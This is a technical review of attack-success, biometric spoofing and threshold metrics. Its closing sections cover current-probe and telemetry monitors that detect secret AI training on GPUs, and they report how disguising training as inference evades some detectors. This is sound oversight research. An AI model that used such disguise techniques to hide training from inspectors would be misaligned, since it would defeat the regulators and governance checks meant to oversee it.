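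They define attack success as (A₀ − A)/A₀, where A₀ is the classifier's accuracy without the attack and A is its accuracy with it. A fall from 90 to 45 per cent would count as 50 per cent success. In the real-time trial, success exceeded 50 per cent at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −4 decibels, while 99.7 per cent of packets still arrived correctly. If the ratio follows the usual convention for amplitudes, −4 decibels means that the perturbation averaged about 63 per cent of the symbols' strength. At −2 decibels, the classifier did no better than guessing among the five activities. The real-time results followed the same trend as the tests on recorded data, but the attack was slightly more successful at low strengths.

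The attack's effect varied widely between activities, which the averages don't show. At −3 decibels, it reduced one classifier's recognition of falls almost to zero but affected running much less. On the researchers' own dataset, the classifiers labelled most of the perturbed recordings as "turn". Getting a particular false label would have been much harder for an attacker than these figures suggest.

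Attacks that plan a perturbation for a whole recording tend to concentrate it on a few critical moments, so they have little effect on a classifier whose window misses those moments. The method of Kim and colleagues spreads the perturbation more evenly, so the attacker does not need to know when the window starts. The method also worked better when the surroundings changed. After training on data in which obstacles blocked the direct path between the radios, it needed −3 decibels to reduce a classifier in a clear space to chance accuracy, whereas a simpler imitation method needed 3 decibels, or twice the amplitude.

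Shielding would block the Wi-Fi signal, and any filter that passes genuine symbols also passes the altered ones. The main hardware obstacle for the attacker is that ordinary Wi-Fi chips do not let software change these symbols. Among software defences, filtering the measurements with principal component analysis weakened the attack considerably, but the simpler imitation method then became the most effective attack.

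*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) fabricates a different activity instead of disturbing the measurements of a real one. A metasurface is a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves, and the researchers used one to imitate the reflections from a moving person. Their classifier distinguished clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving with 92.0 per cent accuracy on genuine recordings. The attack deceived it even when the attacker could not observe the victim's radio channel and had to rely on a physical replica of the setup or a separate listening antenna. Noise limited which activities the attacker could fake. It masked slow ones such as sitting down, which produce little high-frequency signal, and biased the classifier towards predicting "walking".

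## Metrics for scoring vulnerability

Two testers can run the same attack on the same recordings and report different success rates if they divide by different totals or count different events as successes.

### One attack, several scores

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 recorded readings before an attack and 540 after it, and the 100 readings it originally mislabeled are still mislabeled. In the table, y is a reading's true label, ŷ is the classifier's label before the attack, ŷ′ is its label after the attack, and # is the number of readings that meet the condition.

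| Metric | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | #(ŷ = y) / 1,000 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | #(ŷ′ = y) / 1,000 | 54% |
| Error under attack | #(ŷ′ ≠ y) / 1,000 | 46% |
| Attack success rate on initially correct readings | #(ŷ = y and ŷ′ ≠ y) / #(ŷ = y) | 40% |
| Fooling rate, counting every changed label | #(ŷ′ ≠ ŷ) / 1,000 | 36–46% |

The fooling rate is a range because some of the 100 wrong labels may have changed to other wrong labels.

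The 46 per cent error includes 100 mistakes that the attacker did not cause. Godfrey and colleagues use this measure and call it adversarial success. Their ImageNet network labels about 72.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly, so its success curve starts near 27 per cent at a perturbation budget of zero. The curves for their CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks start near 8 per cent and 1 per cent. If the initially wrong inputs stay wrong under attack, the success rate on the initially correct inputs is (S − e)/(1 − e), where S is the reported success and e is the error without an attack. A reported 50 per cent on ImageNet then becomes about 31 per cent.

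Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking only the images that a network labels correctly and dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of those images. The resulting success rate of 40 per cent describes the attack better, but it doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy before the attack. If a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 readings right and loses 10 of them under attack, the attack success rate is only 10 per cent, even though the classifier gets 90 per cent of readings wrong without any attack.

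Success rates for targeted attacks have a similar problem. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) studies classifiers that identify a transmitter from peculiarities of its signal. It defines the targeted success rate as the number of signals that receive the attacker's chosen label, divided by the number of test signals. Taken literally, this includes signals that came from the chosen transmitter and were labelled correctly. With ten equally common transmitters, a perfect classifier would therefore have a targeted success rate of 10 per cent without any attack.

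The term "fooling rate" has at least three meanings. In *GENADA* (2026), a study of attacks on time-series classifiers, it is the share of all inputs whose predicted label changes. The study's datasets have only two labels, so changing a wrong prediction corrects it and raises both the fooling rate and the accuracy. *SAIPAS* (2025), which attacks radar target recognition, counts only initially correct inputs and averages the rates across classes. Suppose 900 readings were initially correct, 800 from one class and 100 from another. If the attack changed 280 of the first class and 80 of the second, the class average would be 57.5 per cent, although only 40 per cent of the 900 readings changed. Dohmatob and colleagues, in their bounds, define the fooling rate without using the true labels and assume the best possible attacker.

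The definition of robust accuracy also varies. Strictly, it is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* instead reports the share of inputs for which an attack finds no perturbation that changes the classifier's original label, whether or not that label was correct. In the example, this share would be 64 per cent if the attack changed none of the wrong labels.

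The same study reports two versions of this score because its attack software solves a simplified problem. For example, the software may hold the scaling of the data fixed, whereas the real system recalculates it for each altered recording. For the second version, the researchers turn each candidate back into a signal and run it through the full processing. They count a success only if the signal stays within the original limits and the label still changes. Object detectors need an additional rule for success, such as how much a phantom object's box must overlap a chosen location.

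These differences make published scores hard to compare. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) covers 86 studies and reports results from different datasets, models and metrics, without rerunning the attacks under a common protocol.

### Smallest perturbations and success curves

Attack success rate and robust accuracy depend on a chosen budget ε. A tester can instead look for the smallest successful perturbation of each input, which is the input's margin:

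m(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.

An input's margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier get it wrong, so it is zero for an input that is already misclassified. Testers often report the median margin over the test inputs, and should say whether they included those zeros and how they handled inputs on which every attack failed. A search may miss the smallest successful perturbation, so the measured margin can be larger than the true margin but never smaller.

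*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that some papers report success at a fixed budget and others report the median perturbation size, which hampers comparison. The two can even rank classifiers differently. Suppose two classifiers both label the same five readings correctly, and the smallest successful perturbations are as follows:

| Classifier | Smallest successful perturbations | Median | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy at ε = 1 |
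|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.4, 1.5 | 0.9 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.8 | 100% | 0% |

Classifier A has the better median and does better at the larger budget, but an attacker limited to a budget of 0.5 can fool only A, so which classifier is safer depends on what the attacker can do.

A curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. If attack success means error under attack, the curve of success rate against ε is one minus this curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that the robust accuracy curve should be the main tool for evaluating robustness, and estimates it with attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. Since such attacks can miss smaller perturbations, the estimated curve lies on or above the true one.

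Some testers reduce the curve to the area under it, which again requires choosing a budget. The area up to that budget equals the average of the smallest perturbations, with any value above the budget replaced by the budget. Up to ε = 1, the area is 0.64 for classifier A and 0.80 for B. Up to ε = 1.5, it is 0.82 for A and 0.80 for B, which puts A slightly ahead.

### Perturbation-to-signal ratio

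A perturbation's size means little without the size of the signal it alters. The radio-fingerprinting study therefore reports a perturbation-to-signal ratio in decibels:

PSR = 10 log₁₀(P_v / P_x) = 20 log₁₀(‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂),

where P_v is the power of the perturbation and P_x the power of the original signal. This is the signal-to-noise ratio that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use for Wi-Fi, with the opposite sign, so −20 dB means a tenth of the signal's amplitude.

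The perturbation-to-signal ratio depends on what the tester counts as signal. Suppose a walking person's accelerometer measures a steady 1 g from gravity and 0.2 g root-mean-square (RMS) from movement, and the attacker adds an oscillation of 0.1 g RMS. The ratio is about −20 dB against the whole signal, but −6 dB if the software removes gravity first.

Averaging over a recording also hides short bursts. If a perturbation is as strong as the signal but lasts for only a tenth of a steady recording, its ratio over the whole recording is −10 dB, even though it is 0 dB during the burst. The ratio also does not account for frequency, so a tester cannot use it to determine whether the sensor's filter would let the perturbation through.

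### False acceptance, false rejection and equal error rate

Some sensor-based classifiers check identity. The user claims to be a particular person, and the system compares a new measurement with a template stored for that person. It accepts the claim if the similarity score reaches the decision threshold. Two error rates describe the result:

- false acceptance rate = impostor attempts that the system accepts / all impostor attempts;
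- false rejection rate = genuine attempts that the system rejects / all genuine attempts.

Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they match. For example, a system that wrongly accepts 8 per cent of impostors and wrongly rejects 8 per cent of genuine users at the same threshold has an equal error rate of 8 per cent.

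The equal error rate lets a tester compare systems without first choosing a threshold. But few operators run a system at the threshold where its false accept and false reject rates are equal, and two systems with the same equal error rate can differ greatly at a stricter one. The rate also depends on who the impostors are. In an ordinary accuracy test, they are other people who present their own measurements without trying to imitate anyone, so a low equal error rate does not show that a system resists attack.

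### A test on brain signals

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley (2026) tested identity checks based on electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. They used six public datasets. In two, people watched rapid sequences of faces or letters; in two, they imagined moving a hand; and in two, they rested, with separate recordings for open and closed eyes.

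The software summarises each recording by how the signals at different electrodes vary together, which discards their timing. A nearest-centroid classifier compares this summary with the claimed person's average, while a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier estimates the probability that the recording belongs to that person.

The attacker has a recording of brain activity, not necessarily the target's, and learns only whether the system accepts each attempt. A program chooses one of eight ways to alter the recording, such as adding noise, shuffling segments or mixing one electrode's signal into another's. It gradually favours those that have earned the most reward. The reward is weighted 70 per cent on acceptance and 30 per cent on keeping the change small. The test is digital, and each run makes 1,000 attempts using recorded data.

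Tapal and Bagley set the decision threshold at the p-th percentile of the genuine users' scores. With p = 10, the system should reject about 10 per cent of genuine attempts, and a larger p makes it stricter. (This p has no connection with the p of an ℓp norm or with statistical significance.)

At p = 10, the attack achieved false acceptance rates of 0.58 to 0.81 against naive Bayes on the resting recordings, but at most 0.001 on the visual and imagined-movement tasks. These figures do not show that the attack is powerful or that it works only on people at rest.

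An attacker does not need to alter a resting recording. With the nearest-centroid classifier, the system accepted between 81 and 90 per cent of unmodified recordings from the wrong person, and 76 to 86 per cent under attack. Attacker lift, Tapal and Bagley's term for the rate under attack minus the rate for unmodified recordings, was negative for all four sets of resting recordings. The program had to alter every recording, even though leaving them unmodified would have worked better. The high false acceptance rate therefore measures how badly the identity check works, with or without an attack.

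Nearest-centroid remained vulnerable under a stricter threshold. Raising p from 5 to 25 lowered its false acceptance rate under attack from about 0.88–0.93 to 0.52–0.70, but also made it reject roughly a quarter of genuine attempts.

The near-zero rates for the visual tasks are partly due to a threshold that was far too strict. Naive Bayes had few recordings to learn from, and its threshold, intended to reject 10 per cent of genuine attempts, rejected 78.5 per cent of new ones on one visual dataset and 52.4 per cent on the other. The nearest-centroid classifier is a fairer test for these tasks. The attack raised its false acceptance rate from 0.103 to 0.135 on one dataset and from 0.111 to 0.162 on the other.

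The evidence of resistance is better for imagined movement, where naive Bayes rejected genuine users at close to the intended rate and had an equal error rate below 0.02. However, the template and test recordings came from the same session. When Tapal and Bagley tested nearest-centroid on a later session of one imagined-movement dataset, its equal error rate rose from 0.076 to 0.354. False acceptance under attack hardly changed, at about 0.05, so the gap between sessions mainly hurt genuine users.

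### Presentation-attack rates

When an attacker holds a fake up to a real sensor, biometrics specialists call it a presentation attack. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard numbered 30107-3, sets out how to test systems that try to detect such attacks. It groups fakes into species, each of which has its own production method. Fake fingerprints of different people are one species if they share a material and a recipe. The standard defines these rates, among others:

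- Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER): the share of attacks with one species that the detector takes for genuine.
- Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER): the share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks.
- Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR): the share of impostor attacks with one species that the whole system accepts.

APCER is the share of fakes that pass the spoof detector. IAPAR is the share that the whole system accepts, which also requires a match with the target's template. If 30 per cent of fakes pass the detector and a third of those match, APCER is 30 per cent and IAPAR is 10 per cent. A tester who reports only IAPAR will miss a poor detector when a strict matcher rejects most of the fakes it lets through.

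The 2023 edition added a relative rate, RIAPAR, the sum of IAPAR and the false rejection rate at a fixed threshold. A system that rejects everybody has an IAPAR of zero but a RIAPAR of 100 per cent. Naive Bayes would have a RIAPAR of about 79 per cent on the first visual EEG dataset, despite accepting no attacks.

Many papers also average APCER and BPCER. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), a study of iris spoof detection, notes that the standard deprecated this average in 2017, though researchers still report it for comparison with earlier work. A detector that misses 20 per cent of attacks but flags no genuine users has the same average, 10 per cent, as one that catches every attack but flags 20 per cent of genuine users.

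The miss rate also depends on which fakes are counted. Some are so unconvincing that the sensor does not react, and ISO/IEC has a separate rate for them. If an attacker presents 100 fakes, 40 get no reaction, and 6 of the other 60 pass, the miss rate is 6 per cent of all fakes, or 10 per cent of those the sensor registered.

### Averages, worst cases and weak attacks

An average over attack methods can be misleading, because an attacker who can choose between methods will choose the one that works. ISO/IEC gives an example with ten species of fake. One system detects 90 per cent of the attacks overall but misses every attack with the tenth species, while another detects 85 per cent of the attacks with each species. Anyone who discovers the tenth species can defeat the first system every time, so it would be the better system only if something else kept attackers from using that species. The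 standard therefore rates species separately and defines a worst-case APCER, the rate for the most successful species within a given level of attacker skill and resources.

Miss rates for face-recognition spoofs can vary widely with the type of attack. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 spoof detectors from 45 developers for NIST. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of genuine images. The best detector for each type of impersonation attack missed between 0 and 13 per cent of attacks. For one type of attack meant to avoid recognition, the best detector missed 62 per cent.

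Pooling the results would have hidden this variation, because about half of the impersonation images came from a single attack type, and the best detector missed 1.2 per cent of those. The attack type with the 13 per cent miss rate supplied only about one image in fifteen.

Averages can hide vulnerable people as well as effective methods. In one of the EEG tests on imagined movement, an attack that used a substitute model had an average false acceptance rate of 0.114. The system accepted no attacks against ten of the 20 participants, but for six others the rate was between 0.14 and 0.62.

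For digital attacks, a tester can calculate the per-input worst case by counting an input as fooled if any attack succeeds. Suppose one attack changes the labels of 270 of 900 correctly classified readings, another changes 180, and 90 readings are in both groups. The average success rate is 25 per cent, but an attacker who can try both methods succeeds on 360 readings, or 40 per cent.

Adding attacks can only raise the measured success rate, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. The measured rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve within the same limits, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against that attacker. Godfrey and colleagues made this kind of error by using step sizes too small to reach their nominal budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* also attributes unreliable comparisons between attacks to faulty implementations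 and unequal computing budgets.

Tapal and Bagley attacked a third classifier, a linear support vector machine, on the visual tasks. The program that chose between eight kinds of change achieved a false acceptance rate of about 0.01. Two attacks that used neural networks to generate perturbations reached 0.19 to 0.20, about 20 times as high, with the same number of attempts. A tester who had run only the first program would have judged the classifier almost immune. The order was reversed against the nearest-centroid classifier, so neither kind of attack would have been enough on its own.

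The stronger attacks on the support vector machine also used large perturbations, at 32 to 48 per cent of the original signal's magnitude (roughly −10 to −6 dB). An automatic check might catch changes of that size, so the tester should report the perturbation size with the success rate.

### How much a few trials can rule out

Physical trials are slow, and testers often have only a few dozen. If the true success rate is r and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

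r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 attempts this gives 13.9 per cent. A system that has resisted all 20 may therefore still fail about one time in seven. The bound falls slowly as the number of attempts grows:

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation. A single success in 20 attempts raises the bound to about 22 per cent.

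These bounds are more worrying if an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true success rate is 14 per cent per attempt, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about 53 per cent.

Attempts are seldom fully independent, though. Twenty presentations of one mask to one camera mostly show how that mask performs, and another copy could do better. ISO/IEC notes that the uncertainty for each species depends on how many fakes and how many people the test includes. The best face detector that Ngan and colleagues tested on flexible silicone masks missed none, but on only 207 images. Even if all 207 were independent, the true miss rate could be 1.4 per cent. That detector was also picked as the best of 82 on the same images, which favours detectors that were lucky.

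A tester who reports the worst of several small samples tends to overstate vulnerability, because chance inflates the highest observed rate. Suppose ten species of fake each have a true success rate of 5 per cent and the tester tries each one 20 times. More than half the time, at least one species will succeed three times or more, an observed rate of at least 15 per cent. The tester can remove this bias by repeating the trials with the species that appeared worst and reporting only the new results.

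More trials reduce uncertainty only about the types of fake tested. Fingerprint fakes can differ in material, thickness, moisture, temperature and age, and ISO/IEC estimates that current materials alone allow tens of thousands of species, or types of fake. A proper statistical analysis would require hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the resulting error rates still would not apply to new materials.

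## Alarm thresholds and passing marks

An attack success rate alone doesn't establish whether a system is safe enough. Someone must also decide how strong an attack to test, how suspicious an input must look before the system reacts, and how much failure to accept. Engineers call all three limits thresholds, so they are easy to confuse.

### Budget, decision threshold and passing mark

The perturbation budget ε is part of the test. Raising it allows stronger attacks, so the measured attack success rate can rise even though the system has not changed. The decision threshold is part of the system. It is the score above which a detector raises a flag or accepts a claim, and moving it changes how the system treats every later input. The passing mark is the error or attack success rate below which a certifier or buyer declares the system acceptable, and changing it affects only that verdict.

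Suppose a lock identifies people by their walk and opens when a similarity score reaches 0.8. A tester alters recordings of strangers by at most ε = 1, and the lock accepts 6 per cent of the altered recordings. The buyer's passing mark is a maximum of 7 per cent, so the lock passes. At ε = 2, the same lock might accept 15 per cent and fail. The maker could then raise the decision threshold to 0.9, which might reduce the rate to 5 per cent but would also lock out more residents. Or the buyer could raise the passing mark to 20 per cent, and the lock would pass without becoming safer.

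The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies sign-in products under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). These let the vendor choose the decision threshold but require the laboratory to keep it fixed during testing. Otherwise, a vendor could use a strict threshold against fakes and a lenient one for genuine users, and pass both tests with settings that no customer would have at once.

### Setting a decision threshold from legitimate data

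The builder of a detector usually has plenty of legitimate data and few examples of attacks, so it is common to set the threshold from legitimate data alone. The builder picks an acceptable false-alarm rate α, scores a set of legitimate recordings, and places the threshold τ so that a fraction α of the scores lie above it:

τ = Q₁₋α{s(x)},

where s(x) is the score of recording x, with higher scores more suspicious, and Q₁₋α is the quantile that a fraction 1 − α of the scores do not exceed. With 340 recordings and α = 0.05, 17 of them score above τ.

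These recordings should be separate from the detector's training data. A detector tends to give its own training data low suspicion scores, so a threshold based on those scores would be too low and would cause extra false alarms on new data. The number of recordings also limits how small α can be. With 340 recordings, a target of one false alarm in 1,000 would put the threshold close to the single highest score, which could easily be a fluke.

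The quantile fixes the false-alarm rate on data like the calibration data, but the builder still needs examples of attacks to find out how many the detector misses. Suppose legitimate scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 3:

| Legitimate inputs flagged | Decision threshold | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
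| 5% | 1.64 | 9% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 54% |

The best threshold depends on whom each kind of error harms. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) gives the example of a detector that estimates the probability that a computer chip is training an AI model. A regulator looking for secret training would set a low threshold and accept false alarms, while a company that rents out chips would set a higher one to avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

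### Passing marks for biometric spoofing

Biometrics has explicit passing marks for physical spoofing. The FIDO Alliance requires a laboratory to test 14 types of fake. Six come from an easier group and eight from a harder one, and the laboratory has to tailor four of the harder ones to the product. It makes a fake of each type for each of 15 volunteers and presents each fake ten times, for a total of 150 presentations per type and 2,100 overall. The system may accept at most 22 of the 150 for any type at the lower certification levels, and at most 10 at the higher levels.

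Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* uses a similar measure, the spoof acceptance rate, to sort fingerprint and face readers into three classes. All three can unlock the screen, but only Class 3 can unlock the cryptographic keys that apps use for sensitive operations such as payments. The Android figures below date from July 2024.

| Scheme | Mark for all species together | Mark for any one species |
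|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance, sign-in devices, levels 1 and 1+ | none | 15% |
| FIDO Alliance, sign-in devices, levels 2 and 2+ | none | 7% |
| FIDO Alliance, remote identity checks by face | 4% | 7% |
| Android, Class 3 | 7% | 40% |
| Android, Class 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Android, Class 1 | 30% | 40% |

The two 7 per cent marks are therefore very different. Android strongly recommends that no single species exceed 7 per cent in Class 3, its top class, but the binding limit is 40 per cent. An attacker who knows the best recipe could succeed on two attempts in five against a Class 3 reader. Android also limits the harder species, taken together, to 20 per cent in this class.

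The schemes also differ in how they count fakes that the sensor fails to read. The FIDO Alliance counts each one as a failed attack, whereas Android leaves it out of the total. If the sensor cannot read 50 of 150 presentations and the system accepts 10, the spoof rate is 6.7 per cent under FIDO's rules but 10 per cent under Android's, so the system would pass a 7 per cent limit only under FIDO's rules.

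In Android's procedure for faces and irises, the tester first moves each fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees to find the position that most reliably unlocks the phone, then measures the spoof rate only there.

### What supports the 7 per cent mark

According to Mohan's *Better Biometrics in Android P* (2018), Google chose 7 per cent because most fingerprint readers already had a rate of about that, which made it a reasonable starting point for other kinds of biometrics. The mark thus reflects what fingerprint readers could do in 2018, and is a poor guide to how much spoofing a phone's owner should tolerate. Mohan expected that Google might lower it as sensors improved. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reported that critics thought "strong" protection should mean an error rate closer to 1 per cent.

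The FIDO Alliance has changed its passing marks several times. A 2018 draft allowed a spoof rate of up to 50 per cent for any species, as long as most species stayed below 20 per cent. The group moved to 7 per cent in 2020 and added the 15 per cent level a year later. It argues that vendors will aim well below any mark because results vary between tests and vendors don't want to fail by chance.

If a system's true acceptance rate is 7 per cent for every species of fake, it has roughly an even chance of passing on any one species and almost no chance of passing on all 14. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing at the stricter level, it needs a true rate of about 3 per cent for every species. These figures assume that presentations are independent, but ten presentations of the same fake are not.

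A system that is weak against only one species of fake is much more likely to pass. If it accepts 10 per cent of those fakes and almost none of the others, its chance of passing is about one in nine. The FIDO Alliance requires the upper end of a confidence interval to meet the mark for ordinary false acceptances and rejections, but for spoofing it uses only the observed count. Android recommends enough testing for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so if the measured rate is 7 per cent, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 12 per cent.

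An attacker with a 7 per cent success rate per attempt would have a 30 per cent chance of getting in within five independent attempts, and one with a 15 per cent rate would have a 56 per cent chance. The FIDO Alliance limits remote face checks to five attempts, but laboratories should switch such limits off during testing, so the measured rate applies to a single attempt.

Neither scheme includes a perturbation budget. The FIDO tests cover fakes that take little expertise to make, and Android mainly tests copies of the enrolled person's face or fingerprint. Android leaves out specially designed light sources and patterns, though it acknowledges that these could plausibly work in future. For attacks that bypass the camera and feed altered images straight into a remote face check, the FIDO Alliance requires only that the vendor document its protections and the laboratory check the documentation.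 A pass is therefore evidence of resistance to ordinary fakes but not to adversarial perturbations.

### Recognising AI training from a chip's current

Monitors of AI chips have no agreed passing mark yet, so their designers have to work out how much error a useful monitor can have. Some proposed international agreements would restrict the training of powerful AI models, and inspectors would need to check what a data centre's chips were doing. Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw current in a different pattern during training, which adjusts a model's parameters, than during inference, which uses a finished model. The attacker here is the chip's operator, who can run any software but cannot touch the inspector's probe.

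Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and sampled the current about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, of which 510 captured training and 170 captured inference, using 17 openly available language models. The other 250 captured an idle chip or computing unrelated to AI.

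Software calculates 30 features from each recording: 22 describe how the signal's power is spread over frequencies, and eight describe how its strength varies over time. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classifies the recording as AI work or not. If it is AI work, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. The method was right 97 per cent of the time on language models that the forests had not been trained on, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing the most common class. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent after the researchers reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256.

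Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which they published this figure. The slowdown is the nearest equivalent to a perturbation budget here, because the operator can change the current only by changing the work. A regulator could reasonably ignore a disguise that made training too slow to be worthwhile.

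Rahman and Tajdari tried a cheaper method that needs no probe. Once a second, they read nine of the GPU's own counters, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, and a random forest classified windows of up to a minute using 166 features from each. With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate, detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. At that rate, a monitor that checked one window after another would raise nearly four false flags an hour on each GPU. The operator's software could also falsify the counters, so the method depends on tamper-resistant hardware to report them.

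### Disguises held out of training

A detector trained on examples of a disguise will usually recognise it again, but a determined operator will look for a disguise that was not in the training data. To simulate this, a tester trains the detector on all the disguises except one, measures how often it catches the omitted one, and repeats this for each disguise.

Gargiulo and Kulp compared three versions of their detector. The ranges show how much the detection rate could vary with the language models chosen:

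| Disguise | Trained on no disguises | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four, tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Third | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Fourth | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |

Training on some disguises helped the detector catch others, though it helped much less with the fourth. Without the held-out test, the researchers would have seen only the last column and might have concluded that the detector caught nearly everything.

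They then added a rule that checks for a brief event characteristic of training, which raised detection of the fourth disguise to 98–100 per cent even when that disguise was held out. They set the rule's threshold at the lowest value that caused no new false alarms on their undisguised recordings, so the lack of false alarms on those recordings is no evidence that the rule is safe. Some false alarms did appear when they calibrated the rule on part of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

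Rahman and Tajdari found an even larger gap with 20 families of disguise. Their detector caught every disguise it had trained on. It caught an average of 92.2 per cent on held-out families, but only 42.6 per cent on the hardest one.

Even held-out tests may overstate a detector's performance, because the same people invented all the disguises and a real operator may use one that is less similar. The operator may also learn how the detector works. When Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises with full knowledge of an earlier version, it missed up to 94 per cent of the disguised training. Retraining restored detection to 100 per cent for the disguises used in retraining, but only to between 43 and 87 per cent for similar ones that were left out.

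### Flagging departures from declared work

Another approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) assumes that the operator declares what a GPU will run and that an inspector records the declared work. No training workloads or disguises are used to fit the detector, so every disguise is held out.

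Kimpson recorded one H200 for 23.4 hours, sampling the current about 200,000 times a second. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and an idle chip. Software cut the signal into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each, adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp.

Kimpson trained an isolation forest on 680 windows of declared work. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features, so an unusual window is isolated after only a few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of 340 other declared windows, half from text generation and half from the idle chip, which gave τ = 0.629.

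The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows containing training, for every disguise. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of text-generation windows and 0.1 per cent of idle ones, far below the nominal 5 per cent. The 5 per cent rate applied to the calibration data as a whole, where idle windows happened to score high, so the detector flagged about 9 per cent of them but hardly any text-generation windows. A threshold set at a quantile of mixed data does not guarantee the same false-alarm rate for each kind of legitimate input.

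These detection rates do not show that the method beats that of Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson's recordings did not include the type of disguise that had most often defeated earlier detectors, and none of the disguises were designed to defeat this detector. The window-by-window detection rates also came from data that Kimpson used during development. Scores for declared work (0.39 to 0.68) and training (0.66 to 0.71) overlapped slightly.

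Kimpson's results also give a reason to test on held-out legitimate work as well as held-out disguises. Two random forests, built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings using their recipe, classified the new windows. The forest built with disguises in its data caught all three runs that hid training in one particular way, but it also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The forest built without disguises wrongly flagged only 2.4 per cent of prompt reading but missed one of the hidden runs completely. Tests with new disguises alone would have favoured the first forest, even though it would raise constant alarms about permitted work.

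### From single flags to alarms

A continuous monitor checks so many windows that even a low error rate produces frequent flags. A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring several flags close together. Kimpson's monitor starts a new five-second window every second, raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows have flags, and ends it after five consecutive windows without a flag.

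If an alarm requires at least three flags in a group of five windows, and each legitimate window has an independent 5 per cent chance of being flagged, a group of legitimate windows triggers a false alarm only about 0.12 per cent of the time. During an attack, a given group triggers an alarm 94 per cent of the time if the detector flags 80 per cent of attack windows, but only 16 per cent of the time if it flags 30 per cent. A long attack is still more likely to trigger an alarm at some point because it spans many groups.

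Kimpson's neighbouring five-second windows overlap by four seconds, so they are not independent. A single brief disturbance can therefore appear in five consecutive windows and set off an alarm on its own. The rule works better against isolated flags. The detector flagged five of 850 non-overlapping windows of text generation, and each was the first window in its recording.

On the test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, within declared work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted, with a median delay of three seconds. However, 47 began while an alarm was already on, so they are weaker evidence that the monitor can detect an episode without an earlier alarm. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and the chip was idle at the time. With looser and stricter persistence rules, from two flags in three windows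 to five in five, it still detected every episode and raised at most six false alarms.

An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost continuously during undeclared computing unrelated to AI, which was correct under its rules. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

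### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

If a single GPU's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours held across 10,000 GPUs, inspectors would face about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or one every three seconds. If ten of those GPUs were secretly training a model, the real alarms would be hard to find among the false ones.

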